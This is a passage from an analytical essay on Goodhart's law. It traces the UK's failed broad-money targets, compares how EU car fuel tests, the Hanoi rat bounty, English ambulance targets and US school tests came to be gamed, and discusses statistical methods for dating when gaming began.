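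Fforde, in *Setting monetary objectives*, a 1982 conference paper by an adviser to the Governor of the Bank of England, gives two further attractions. Volatile inflation had made interest rates hard to interpret, since a rate of 10% is expensive when prices rise by 3% a year and cheap when they rise by 15%. Broad money also fitted into the government's accounts:

change in sterling M3 ≈ government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + bank lending + flows from abroad

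A target for sterling M3 therefore put pressure on the government to borrow less.

### The estimates of 1970

The Radcliffe committee, an official inquiry, dismissed the money supply as a guide to policy in 1959. According to Needham in *The 1981 Budget*, the Bank of England set up a group in 1968 to test whether the public's demand for money was stable, and Goodhart was the main author of the group's final report.

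In the 1970 version of *The importance of money*, Goodhart and Crockett reviewed American and British estimates of how much money people hold at different levels of income and interest rates. When interest rates rose by a tenth, for example from 4% to 4.4%, people typically reduced their money holdings by between 1% and 10%. This was enough evidence to reject the extreme views that money hardly mattered or that nothing else did. But they described the link with interest rates as "neither particularly strong nor stable", and found a much closer association between money and economic activity.

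British researchers also had little data. Fforde notes that comprehensive monetary statistics had become available only in the 1960s. For much of that decade, official ceilings limited how much banks could lend, so nobody could tell from the figures how banks would behave without the ceilings.

### The breakdown of 1971–73

In September 1971 the Treasury and the Bank of England introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. They removed the lending ceilings, and the largest banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. The Bank would now try to control broad money mainly through interest rates. Banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue many more certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for such deposits.

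In a 1974 Bank of England study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 forecasts were too low in nine of the ten quarters, and the error was statistically significant in eight. M3 grew by about 75% over the period, and companies' holdings of it grew by about 100%. M1 grew by only about 20%, and its forecast errors were significant in just two quarters.

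Hacche attributed the failure mainly to the reform. Banks were now paying competitive rates on large deposits, so companies held more of their wealth in that form. This would affect M3 but not M1, which is what happened. The Canadian government had removed similar restrictions on banks in 1967, and Canada's monetary figures then behaved in much the same way, years before the country published a monetary target.

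Some of the growth came from arbitrage, known as "round tripping". Banks charged their best customers one percentage point above a base rate that they adjusted slowly, while the rates they paid on large deposits moved quickly with the market. If the base rate was 10% and a bank paid 12% on large deposits, a company could borrow £1 million at 11%, deposit it at 12% and make £10,000 a year. This would raise M3 by £1 million without anyone spending more. Hacche thought arbitrage caused sharp short-term movements in M3 but probably had no lasting effect on its growth.

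Round tripping inflated M3 without affecting the goal, as gaming does, but the companies did it for the £10,000 and had no interest in M3. They also had no published target to respond to, though officials had an unpublished one, which Needham traces to March 1972. The Bank's equations, which were failing by then, implied that M3 would have to grow by 20% to accommodate the government's plans for economic growth, so officials adopted 20% as the target. M3 grew by 27%. The next year they aimed for no more than 15%, and M3 grew by 25%.

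### What Goodhart was describing

Goodhart stated his law in 1975, a year before the government began to publish annual monetary targets and four years before Margaret Thatcher took office, so it was not a response to her targets. He was looking back on the failure of relationships he had helped to estimate.

When the UK began targeting the money supply in 1976, officials had no equation for M3 or sterling M3 that they could use for policy, according to Hotson's *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010). Hotson joined the Bank of England as a junior economist in 1978 and later studied the official papers. According to an internal note of September 1977, researchers could find "no obvious simple, single equation" for the demand for M3. Hotson's account contradicts Wood's *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, in which the Bank's evidence of a stable demand for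 money helped lead to the targets. If Hotson is right, the episode is not a clear example of targeting ruining a reliable measure.

The government had other reasons for announcing targets. The pound was falling in 1976, and the Chancellor, Denis Healey, later wrote that he published the targets largely to placate the financial markets. Hotson describes them as a device to restrain government spending. Hotson's account is more convincing than Wood's because it rests on internal documents and explains why officials targeted M3 even though their equations for M1 worked better.

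Goodhart himself supported annual targets in the late 1970s. According to Hotson, he thought they would counteract politicians' habit of delaying interest rate rises. A target can impose this discipline even if its link with inflation is weak.

### The corset

In December 1973 the authorities introduced the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the "corset". It limited how fast each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. The share rose in steps from 5% to 50%. At the highest step, a bank that took an extra £100 deposit at 16% interest owed the depositor £16 a year but could lend only £50, so it would have had to charge 32% to break even.

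Few banks paid significant penalties before late 1979, partly because they found ways round the scheme. A company that wanted to borrow could issue a bill, a promise to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. Its bank guaranteed the bill for a fee, and an investor bought it instead of making a bank deposit. The bill was almost as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit, but the transaction created no deposit, so it added nothing to the bank's controlled total or to sterling M3.

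The Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, tracks the "bill leak", the value of bank-guaranteed bills held outside the banking system.

| Corset in force | Bill leak near the start | Bill leak at the end or peak |
|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | £350 million | £500 million |
| November 1976 to August 1977 | £320 million | £430 million |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £150 million | nearly £2,700 million |

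Sterling M3 was roughly £60 billion in 1980, so the leak at its peak equalled 4% to 5% of it. If all of this lending would otherwise have passed through bank deposits, the leak's growth from early 1978 would have reduced the recorded growth of sterling M3 by about two percentage points a year, at a time when the target ranges were four points wide.

The leak was larger in the final period, but that period was also longer than the others and demand for loans was stronger, so the increase does not prove that banks had become better at evasion. In 1976–77 demand was weak, and the Bank of England found that banks had not fully used the loopholes available to them.

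Banks' behaviour between the periods of control is better evidence of learning. The limit on each bank depended on its recent level of deposits, so a bank that expected the corset to return had a reason to build up its deposits first. Between July 1977 and June 1978, when the corset was off, the deposits it had covered grew by 21% and sterling M3 by 14%. The authorities responded by basing the next limits on average deposits between November 1977 and April 1978, a period that ended before they announced the scheme's return.

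The end of exchange controls in October 1979 made the corset harder to enforce, because British residents could freely deposit and borrow sterling abroad. The authorities abolished it in June 1980. Much of the hidden lending then returned to the banks, and sterling M3 grew by more than 5% in the first month and more than 7% in the first three months. In his 1981 Budget speech, the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, said the corset had only made the published figures "artificially low" (Hansard, 1981).

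Banks evaded the corset to avoid penalties on interest-bearing deposits, and distorted sterling M3 only as a side effect. One of their methods, shifting loans to discount houses, affected only the controlled total. These firms dealt in short-term debt and were exempt from the corset, but deposits with them still counted towards sterling M3. Sterling M3 therefore tended to grow faster than the controlled deposits while the corset was in force.

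### Published targets and the retreat from them

In July 1976 Healey announced that M3 should grow by about 12% in the financial year, and it grew by 10%. In December he switched the target to sterling M3. By Needham's figures, sterling M3 grew by 16% in 1977–78, against a target of 9–13%, and by 11% in 1978–79, against a target of 8–12%. The corset was in force for most of 1978–79, so banks' evasion may have helped the government meet that year's target.

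The Thatcher government kept sterling M3 and gave it a larger role. In March 1980 Howe announced the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which set a target of 7–11% growth for the first year and lowered it by one point a year to 4–8% in 1983–84. Hotson recalls that mainly financial analysts and a few specialist journalists had studied the monthly figures before this. After the announcement, each overshoot embarrassed the government politically.

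Within months, sterling M3 was growing much faster than planned, which suggested that the Bank should raise interest rates. But the economy was in a deep recession, the pound was very strong, and inflation fell from 22% in May 1980 to 13% the following January. The Governor, Gordon Richardson, compared sterling M3 to a garden thermometer that gives a warm reading when there is frost on the ground. The authorities cut interest rates in July and again in November, although sterling M3 was still above target.

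They also found a more direct way to reduce sterling M3, which they called "overfunding". Suppose the government needs to borrow £8 billion but sells £10 billion of debt to pension funds and other investors outside the banks. The investors pay from their bank deposits. The government spends £8 billion back into the economy but keeps £2 billion, so sterling M3 is £2 billion lower than if it had sold only £8 billion of debt. The Bank of England can then use the £2 billion to buy companies' bills from the banks. The companies still owe as much as before, but they now owe some of it to the Bank of England.

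According to a written answer in Hansard (1983), the heavy debt sales of 1981 and 1982 were largely meant to restrain broad money. Of everything the authorities did, this comes closest to gaming, and it fits Goodhart's later remark that authorities want to be seen to hit their targets. But the sales also had a real effect, because investors held less money and more long-term debt, which may have made them a little less ready to spend. Fforde presents this overfunding as a way to offset another distortion, caused by high inflation, which had driven companies to borrow from banks instead of issuing long-term bonds.

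The government also changed the targets. In 1982 Howe raised the range for 1982–83 from 5–9% to 8–12% and applied it to three measures of money. In 1984 his successor, Nigel Lawson, dropped two measures that were growing too fast and added a very narrow one, mostly cash. Lawson ended overfunding in 1985, sterling M3 began to overshoot again, and he suspended its target that October. The government set a final range of 11–15% in 1986, missed it, and announced no target for broad money in 1987.

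### The Bank's account in 1986

In a lecture at Loughborough University in October 1986, published by the Bank of England as *Financial change and broad money*, the Bank's Governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, explained what had gone wrong. The velocity of broad money had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, except in 1971–73. Since 1980 it had fallen by an average of 4% a year. At that rate, 10% money growth corresponds to national income growth of a little under 6%, so a target based on the old trend would be far too strict.

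The authorities had met only two of the previous six annual targets for sterling M3. One of these was the target for 1982–83, which they met only after raising it.

Leigh-Pemberton's explanation was mostly about competition. Once the authorities removed the corset and exchange controls, banks moved into mortgage lending, which building societies had dominated. Household debt rose from about 40% of annual income in the 1970s to almost 70%. To fund their lending, banks offered savers better terms. In 1980, 71% of deposits at the big London banks were in accounts that paid no interest or in ordinary seven-day savings accounts. By 1985 the figure was 41%. Interest rates had also risen well above inflation, which made deposits more attractive. People and companies could therefore hold more money without intending to spend it.

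Leigh-Pemberton acknowledged that he could not measure these influences separately, but his explanation fits the experience of Germany and Switzerland, which also had monetary targets and had found them easier to meet. He thought this might be because their banks had long offered a full range of services and so had less new competition to adjust to. If targeting alone had destroyed the relationship in Britain, it should have done similar damage in those countries.

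### The order of the failures

| Period | What happened | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–73 | Banks competed for large deposits after the reform | Structural change |
| 1972–73 | Companies borrowed from banks in order to redeposit the money | Structural change, with arbitrage for profit |
| 1973–80 | Banks arranged lending that created no deposits | Evasion by banks |
| 1980 | Lending returned to the banks after the corset ended | Evasion unwinding |
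| 1980–86 | Banks entered the mortgage market and paid more on deposits | Structural change |
| 1981–85 | The government sold more debt than it needed to | Authorities' own intervention |

The authorities set off both periods of structural change by removing controls, so these were partly causal failures too. But they removed the controls for wider reasons, whereas they used overfunding to change the recorded money supply.

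M3 failed without gaming in 1971–73, when banks had nothing at stake. Their stakes began with the corset in December 1973, and the bill leak was already growing during its first 14 months. The first half of this sequence therefore gives the staging claim less support than it seems to, even though banks' evasion came after M3's failure. The Bank of England suggested that controls work best when they are new, because setting up alternative markets takes time and money, but banks adapted quickly in this case.

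The 1980s fit the claim less well, because gaming did not account for a growing share of the gap between measure and goal. The evasion ended when the corset did, and the longest and most damaging failure came from a change in how banks did business.

The claim fits the authorities better, since they had the most to gain from meeting the targets. They relied heavily on overfunding only after finding that interest rates took at least six months to affect sterling M3, and after the 1980 strategy had made each overshoot more embarrassing. But they had already brought back the corset in 1978, when the bill leak was widely known, partly because they feared missing the target. Any period before they began gaming the measure was therefore short.

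### Did broad money keep its value as an indicator?

Some economists thought that broad money had given a useful warning in 1972–73. Hacche describes Artis and Lewis's argument that the demand for money had not shifted, and that the money-demand equations failed because the economy contained more money than people wanted to hold. If so, people would eventually spend the excess and push up prices. Inflation did pass 20% in 1975. M1 would have given much less warning, since it grew by only about 5% in 1973, while M3, the broad measure, grew by 28%.

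Hacche replied that an excess of money should have shown up in M1 too, and that it was hard to see how one could arise when the Bank influenced interest rates rather than directly controlling the quantity of money. Fforde adds that a huge rise in energy prices contributed to the inflation. One episode cannot settle the matter, but M3 gave a better warning than M1 did. In 1982 Fforde still thought that M3 gave some information about the future, while M1 only confirmed what other figures already showed.

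The 1980s are harder to explain on this view, because broad money grew rapidly while inflation fell to about 3% in 1986. Leigh-Pemberton still warned that ignoring broad money would be as unwise as relying on it too heavily. He thought officials could learn from its growth if they looked at who was holding the money and why. That takes judgement and evidence from outside the monetary figures, such as the exchange rate. The government had liked the 1980 targets partly because they seemed to require so little judgement.

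## Do real cases follow the same order?

In the histories of exams, citations and the money supply, gaming began at different points and sometimes stopped again. To compare them, we need four dates for each measure: when an authority adopted it, when someone attached stakes to it, when it first diverged from its goal without gaming, and when gaming first appeared. We can also help test the claim that measures fail in stages by looking at the European fuel-consumption test for cars, a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi, and the English health service's targets for response and waiting times.

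### Fuel tests for European cars

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a laboratory has to measure its fuel consumption. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed series of speeds. The test also gives the car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure, because emissions are proportional to the fuel burned. The goal is low emissions on the road. If a car's official consumption is 5 litres per 100 km and its drivers use 6, the gap between laboratory and road is 20%.

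In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) measured this gap using fuel-card records from about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. Regulators had used the test for roughly a decade before any binding carbon rule depended on it. For models released between 1998 and 2006, the gap stayed between 12% and 20%. The EU announced limits on each carmaker's average emissions in 2007, passed them into law in 2009 and began to enforce them in 2012. Several countries also tied car taxes to the official figures. For models released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy under the new policies was false.

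Carmakers had many ways to game the test. They paid the laboratories, and the rules did not expressly forbid them from modifying the cars they sent. They could remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres. The gap grew for each of the ten brands with the most data.

Drivers might also have widened the gap by driving less economically once their cars used less fuel. If so, the gap should have grown faster for diesel cars, which are more efficient than petrol cars, but it did not. The gap still grew after adjustments for the season, the model and the distance people drove. Adjusting for the car's age as well reduced the rise by 2014 from 41 percentage points to 34. The main weakness is that Reynaert and Sallee had no unaffected carmakers for comparison, because the rules gave every carmaker much the same incentive.

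This case matches the staging claim more closely than any other here, but the dates leave some doubt. After the main adjustments, the gap was about 4 points above its late-1990s level for 2006 models and 8 points above it for 2007 models. The gap was already growing, then, by the time the EU announced the rules, five years before enforcement. We would expect the later growth if engineers were gradually learning to exploit the test. But the limits also tightened between 2012 and 2015, and a car's official figure changes only when the carmaker redesigns the car. So the gap could have grown slowly even if every carmaker had known every loophole in 2007.

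*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, gives a gap of 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. These figures are lower than the Dutch ones, perhaps because company cars tend to have larger gaps, but they show the same long rise.

### A new test, gamed in the other direction

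In September 2017 the EU began to replace its fuel consumption test for cars with one closer to real driving. For cars registered in 2018, German drivers' fuel records show that real consumption exceeded the official figure by 30% under the old test and by about 8% under the new one.

Müller (2018) reported in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* that by July 2018 the European Commission suspected carmakers of inflating their emissions on the new test, which the carmakers denied. The campaign group Transport & Environment explained why they might do this. Carmakers still had to meet their 2020–21 limits on the old test, but the Commission had proposed setting their 2025 limits 15% below their 2021 results on the new one. Higher results on the new test would therefore make the 2025 limits easier to meet without making the 2021 limits harder.

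Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* puts the inflation at about 5% in the measurements and another 4.5% in the values carmakers declared. A car that should have scored 100 grams per kilometre would then score about 110. A 15% cut from 110 is 93.5, so the carmaker would have to reduce the car's real emissions by only 6.5%.

Inflated results would also make the new test look more accurate than it was. If a car emits 120 grams on the road and its true laboratory result is 100, the gap is 20%. Declaring 110 instead reduces the gap to 9%. But this probably explains only a small part of the improvement, because the gap in the German records was still only about 12% for cars registered in 2023, after the baseline year.

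Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry meters that record their fuel use, and EU law requires the European Commission to compare the readings with the official figures. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the Commission found average gaps of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel in cars registered in 2021. Díaz and colleagues, who had readings from far more cars, found a gap of about 18% for both fuels in 2021 and 19% in 2023. That one-point rise is too small to show whether gaming has returned. The European Environment Agency (2026) published another year of readings in September.

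The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on both a rechargeable battery and an engine. Their on-road emissions were 265% above the official figure for cars registered in 2021 and 401% above it for those registered in 2023. Díaz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the official formula, which overestimates how much of the distance people drive on electricity.

Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and none on its battery. If the formula assumes that 80% of driving is electric, the official figure is 30 grams. If the true share is 25%, the car emits 112.5 grams, which is 275% more. Now suppose the carmaker fits a larger battery, so the formula assumes 85%, but people drive as before. The official figure falls to 22.5 grams, and actual emissions are now 400% above it.

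Drivers gain nothing by making the official figure wrong, so they aren't gaming it. Carmakers benefit from the low figure, but we can't tell from the readings whether they designed cars to exploit the formula. The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, though an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze later corrections, according to New Energy World.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

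In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, who feared bubonic plague, launched a campaign to kill the city's rats. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* reports that 20,112 were killed on 21 June alone. The authorities also offered the public a one-cent bounty. The historian Michael Vann recounts in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* that they accepted severed tails as proof.

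A tail was a convenient proxy for a dead rat, but people soon found that they could supply tails without killing rats. According to Vann, some cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, while others raised rats for the bounty. This case resembles the cobra story, but archival evidence supports it.

The surviving records are incomplete, and nobody has dated the first tail cut from a live rat. Any period of honest tail collection was probably short, since people could see how to exploit the measure without any experience of it. Even an honest count of tails might have misled the authorities, because rats breed quickly and the number killed is a poor guide to how many are left. The measure would then have failed early without gaming, but the authorities would have needed a count of living rats to detect the failure.

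### Ambulance and emergency targets in England

England's ambulance services had national standards for response times from 1974. After a review in 1996, the government set a new target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes by March 2001. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes what happened from 2002, when the government put more pressure on services to meet the target by counting it towards their "star rating", a published score from zero to three. Hospitals already had these ratings, and six of the chief executives of the first 12 hospitals to get no stars had lost their jobs.

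Three of 32 ambulance services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Services hardly improved at reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, a measure that did not count towards the ratings.

Inspectors discovered that staff at one service had changed response times of just over eight minutes to just under. They then checked every English service's records and found similar changes at about a third of the services. In unaltered records, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response times increase. In altered ones, it jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply afterwards. One service had a jump at every minute, but only because its staff rounded many of the times to the nearest minute.

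The inspectors published these findings in 2003, about a year after the ratings began to cover ambulance services. They estimated that the most dramatic alterations had improved a service's performance by at most 6%, whereas performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so much of the improvement was real. London's ambulance service, for example, went from 40% to 75% after carrying out an improvement plan.

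The target also had flaws that did not depend on gaming. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, point out that each service decided which calls were life-threatening, and that the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some of this variation may have come from deliberate reclassification, which staff at many services alleged, but inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. The eight-minute limit was medically arbitrary. Scottish researchers found that 6% of people whose hearts had stopped survived to leave hospital when an ambulance reached them within 14 minutes. They estimated that survival would rise to 8% if ambulances arrived within eight minutes, and to 10% if they arrived within five. A service got no credit for arriving in nine minutes instead of 13, even though each minute saved improved a patient's chances.

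Wales and Scotland had the same target but no star ratings, and reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. When the Welsh service kept missing the target, the government lowered it to 65% and then 60%. Services that could miss the target by 15 points without public censure had little reason to alter their records. The comparison suggests that the ratings led to both the improvement and the gaming in England, although the inspectors examined only English records.

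Gaming continued at Wiltshire's ambulance service even after inspectors had identified it as one of the worst offenders. Between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership, its control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls. A national review team later designed new targets. The time limit for the most urgent calls became seven minutes, and the clock now stopped only when the right kind of vehicle arrived, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*.

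Hospitals faced a related target of keeping patients in the emergency department for less than four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals gamed the target. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Others left patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which also kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

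Patient surveys provide an audit measure. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported being seen that quickly. In 2004–05, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The survey figure rose by eight points, so waits probably did get shorter. The gap stayed at roughly 20 points, but under the staging claim it should have grown. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, however, and without one from before the ratings we cannot tell how much of the gap came from patients misjudging their waits.

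Bevan and Hood suggest that "honest triers", who share the government's aims and report their results truthfully, eventually start gaming the targets when they see that organisations that do so get better ratings. They may already have known how to game, but now they learn that it is rewarded. Bevan and Hood think the ratings probably increased the share of organisations that gamed. The studies they cite found gaming at between 7% and 33% of organisations, but these studies covered different targets, so they cannot show a trend. Auditors also found in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists. Three had done so for about three years or more, so they must have started before the first star ratings.

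### The cases side by side

The table adds earlier cases of proxy failure. Its dates for gaming are the earliest that anyone has reported or reasonably inferred.

| Measure | Adopted | Stakes attached | Early divergence without gaming | First known gaming | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European car test | Late 1990s | 2007–2012 | Gap of 4–20% before 2007 | Around 2007 | Gradual shift |
| New European car test | 2017 | 2017–2021 | Gap of about 8% in 2018 | 2018, disputed | Immediate gaming, in reverse |
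| Hanoi rat tails | 1902 | 1902 | Not recorded | 1902 | Immediate gaming |
| English ambulance times | 1974; new target 1996 | 2002 | Inconsistent definitions | By 2003 | Immediate gaming |
| English emergency waits | 2000–01 | 2001 | Poor recording systems | By 2003 | Immediate gaming |
| US job-training placements | Before 1982 | 1982 | Not recorded | Before 1982 | Immediate gaming |
| Italian citation counts | Before 2010 | 2010–2012 | Scientists cite for many reasons | 2013, perhaps earlier | Immediate gaming |
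| Exams in a US school district | 1987 | 1987 | Unfamiliar test | By 1990 | Repeated cycle |
| UK broad money | 1960s | 1973 for banks; 1976 for government | 1971–73 | By early 1975 | Reversal |
| Welsh ambulance times | 1999 | No star ratings | Not recorded | None reported | No known gaming |
| Dutch police clearance rate | Unknown | Unknown | Crime became more violent | None in this episode | No known gaming |

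Only the old car test clearly moved from a stable gap to one that grew through gaming. Exams may do the same under each test, but the process starts again when a new test replaces the old one. The corset led banks to game the money supply figures for a time, and the figures then failed for other reasons. European car testing as a whole also follows a cycle, because the new test closed old loopholes and gave carmakers a new incentive.

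The result depends heavily on which date we count from. Many of these histories begin with a long period without known gaming if we count from when authorities adopted the measure, but that period usually shrinks to a year or two, or disappears, if we count from when they attached stakes to it. In most of these cases, then, people had little to gain by gaming the measure during the early, honest stage, so that stage is weak evidence that they needed years to learn how.

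Even the starting date can be a matter of choice. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) traces the government's targets for ambulances and hospital waits to a 1991 charter. Ambulance gaming came to light in 2003, 29 years after the first national standards, 12 after the charter, seven after the review and about one after the star ratings.

### How the record misleads

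The proportions in the table are not estimates of how often each pattern occurs, because people are more likely to write about a measure that someone has gamed. Suppose people game 20 of every 100 measures, and researchers write up half of the gamed cases but only one in 40 of the others. The literature would then contain ten gamed cases and two others, so gaming would seem to affect 83% of measures instead of 20%. Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* describes the rat bounty as a long-forgotten episode, and a bounty that had worked would probably have stayed forgotten.

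Noise is also much less likely than gaming to attract an investigation. The Dutch fuel-card records happen to cover cars from before the carbon rules, so Reynaert and Sallee could measure the earlier gap. Nobody made a comparable measurement in the rat case. Without such records, a case can look like immediate gaming even if the measure had failed for other reasons first.

Late discovery has the opposite effect, making the honest period look longer than it was. If staff start altering records in the first year and inspectors arrive in the fourth, the first three years look honest. Such delays happened with hospital waiting lists. Bevan and Hood call the evidence of gaming in the health service "largely serendipitous and haphazard", because no one checked the data systematically. Officials who want good results may also prefer not to look for gaming.

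Missing records of early noise make the staging claim look weaker, while late discovery makes it look stronger, and we don't know which effect is larger. The car test is more informative than the other cases because researchers have continuous measurements from before the results had stakes, and those measurements don't depend on anyone confessing or getting caught.

### What seems to decide the order

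Once a measure has stakes, how soon people game it seems to depend most on how much effort that takes. A person can cut off a rat's tail, type a different response time or add a self-citation in seconds. Recalibrating an engine to exploit a fuel test takes engineers and a new version of the car, so even a carmaker that intended to game the test from the start would do it gradually. Teachers need several past exam papers before they can tell which questions come up most often.

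Control over the data also makes gaming easier. Ambulance staff recorded their own response times, and carmakers chose and paid the laboratories. Patient surveys and fuel cards were harder to manipulate, though partly because no one had a reason to try.

The Welsh ambulance case suggests that an easily manipulated measure can go without serious gaming if failure has few consequences. But managers can have reasons to game a measure before officials attach rewards or penalties to it. Job-training centres apparently hid failures before any money depended on their results, and hospitals adjusted waiting lists before they received star ratings. In both cases, managers may have cared about their reputations or expected rewards to follow.

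When a measure is replaced, the sequence can start over, as it does with a new exam, or skip its early stage. The new car test closed many loopholes, but carmakers were already skilled at working with regulations and could see from the proposed targets that a high reading would help them. A replacement probably stays reliable for longer when less of what people learned about gaming the old measure still works.

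## How can the start of gaming be detected?

Scandals and inspections often reveal gaming late, so researchers need a better way to date its start. The main method is to compare the trend in a measure that has consequences for those being measured with the trend in an audit measure, which has none. The year in which the two trends diverge is an estimate of when gaming began.

Researchers have used this method most with American school tests, because the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a convenient audit. NAEP tests samples of pupils across the country and gives no results for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains little by preparing a class for it. Trained staff from outside the school run the tests. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than an ordinary exam could.

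### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools based largely on changes in their scores on a state test, KIRIS. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Barron compared these scores with results from the national NAEP test and found that maths scores had risen roughly four times as much on KIRIS as on NAEP. KIRIS was not a simple multiple-choice exam, and its questions followed the state's standards. But Koretz later argued in Education Week (2008) that even a test that matches the standards can produce inflated scores if teachers can predict what will be on it.

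Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The teachers attributed the first KIRIS gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. This suggests that KIRIS and NAEP scores began to diverge early, though some of the gains may have come from harmless familiarity with a new format.

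Texas had a similar "miracle" on a state test that pupils had to pass to graduate and that affected their teachers' evaluations. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998. Scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, which was close to the national trend. The gap between white and black pupils widened slightly on NAEP but narrowed on the state test, where by 1998 it was about half as large as on NAEP.

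Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, in maths and science, to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools' average scores on these three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with those on the state test. For individual pupils, the correlations with the state test were 0.42 to 0.53. The state test therefore still distinguished strong pupils from weak ones, but it was almost useless for comparing schools, which was one of its main purposes. This could happen if some schools prepared their pupils for the test much more intensively than others. But the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

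Neither state's results show exactly when score inflation began. Klein and colleagues had only two NAEP readings for each comparison, four years apart, so scores on the Texas tests could have begun to diverge from NAEP scores in any year between the two.

More recent data cover many more states. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min estimate that state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They note that theories of score inflation predict a wider gap in a test's early years. An earlier version of the paper, by reardon and colleagues, put the gap at 0.056 in 2009–11, zero in 2011–13, 0.085 in 2013–15, and between 0.040 and 0.055 in later periods, excluding the pandemic.

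These figures don't fit the prediction especially well. The largest gap comes from the years when most states were replacing their tests, so it comes from the few tests that had not changed. But that gap is based on only 26 comparisons, and every period mixes newer and older tests. To find out how the gap changes as a test ages, researchers would have to align the tests by the year each one began.

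### How long detection takes

Suppose that scores on an exam and its audit measure rise equally until some year, after which exam scores rise by 0.10 standard deviations a year and audit scores by 0.03. The gap then grows by 0.07 a year. If each year's estimate of the gap has a standard error of 0.07, the expected gap is one standard error after the first year, two after the second and three after the third. If the estimates match these expected values, a researcher who waits for the gap to exceed two standard errors will detect the change only in the third year.

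Random errors can trigger the alarm early or late. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the measured gap has a 58% chance of exceeding two standard errors by the end of the second year and a 93% chance by the end of the third.

A cumulative-sum test, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the evidence from successive years. Each year the researcher updates a running total:

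new total = old total + (gap / standard error) − 0.5

If the total falls below zero, the researcher resets it to zero. The 0.5 is an allowance that stops small chance gaps from building up. The alarm goes off when the total passes a chosen threshold. In the example, the expected total is 0.5 after one year, 2 after two, 4.5 after three and 8 after four, so a higher threshold means a longer delay.

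| Threshold | Alarm, on the expected figures | False alarms when there is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Year 2 | About one in 21 years |
| 4 | Year 3 | About one in 340 years |
| 5 | Year 4 | About one in 930 years |

The simple two-standard-error rule gives a false alarm about once in 44 years. With its threshold set at about 2.1 to match that rate, the cumulative test is no faster than the simple rule in this example, because the gap grows so quickly. It is faster when a gap is small but persists. If the gap jumped to 0.07 and stayed there, the simple rule would take an average of 6.3 years to detect it and the cumulative test about 4.6. The cumulative test also estimates when the gap opened, by placing it just after the last year in which the total was zero.

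The cumulative test can give a false alarm when applied to school test scores. If a researcher measures every gap from a single starting year with unusual results, the same error enters every later gap, and the total climbs even if nobody is gaming. Averaging the results of several years from before the scores had stakes makes this less likely, but those years may not exist.

Real comparisons can also take much longer than the example. According to reardon and colleagues, a state's two-year change on NAEP has an error of about 0.045. State tests also have errors, because a limited number of shared questions links each year's test to the next, and these errors accumulate. If they are as large as the paper's rough figures suggest, a gap growing at the average rate in one state would take 10 to 14 years to exceed two standard errors. About a third of state tests change every two years, so few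 would last that long. Researchers can detect a gap of this size by pooling many states, but they would struggle to tell when it began in any one state.

### Audit questions inside the live test

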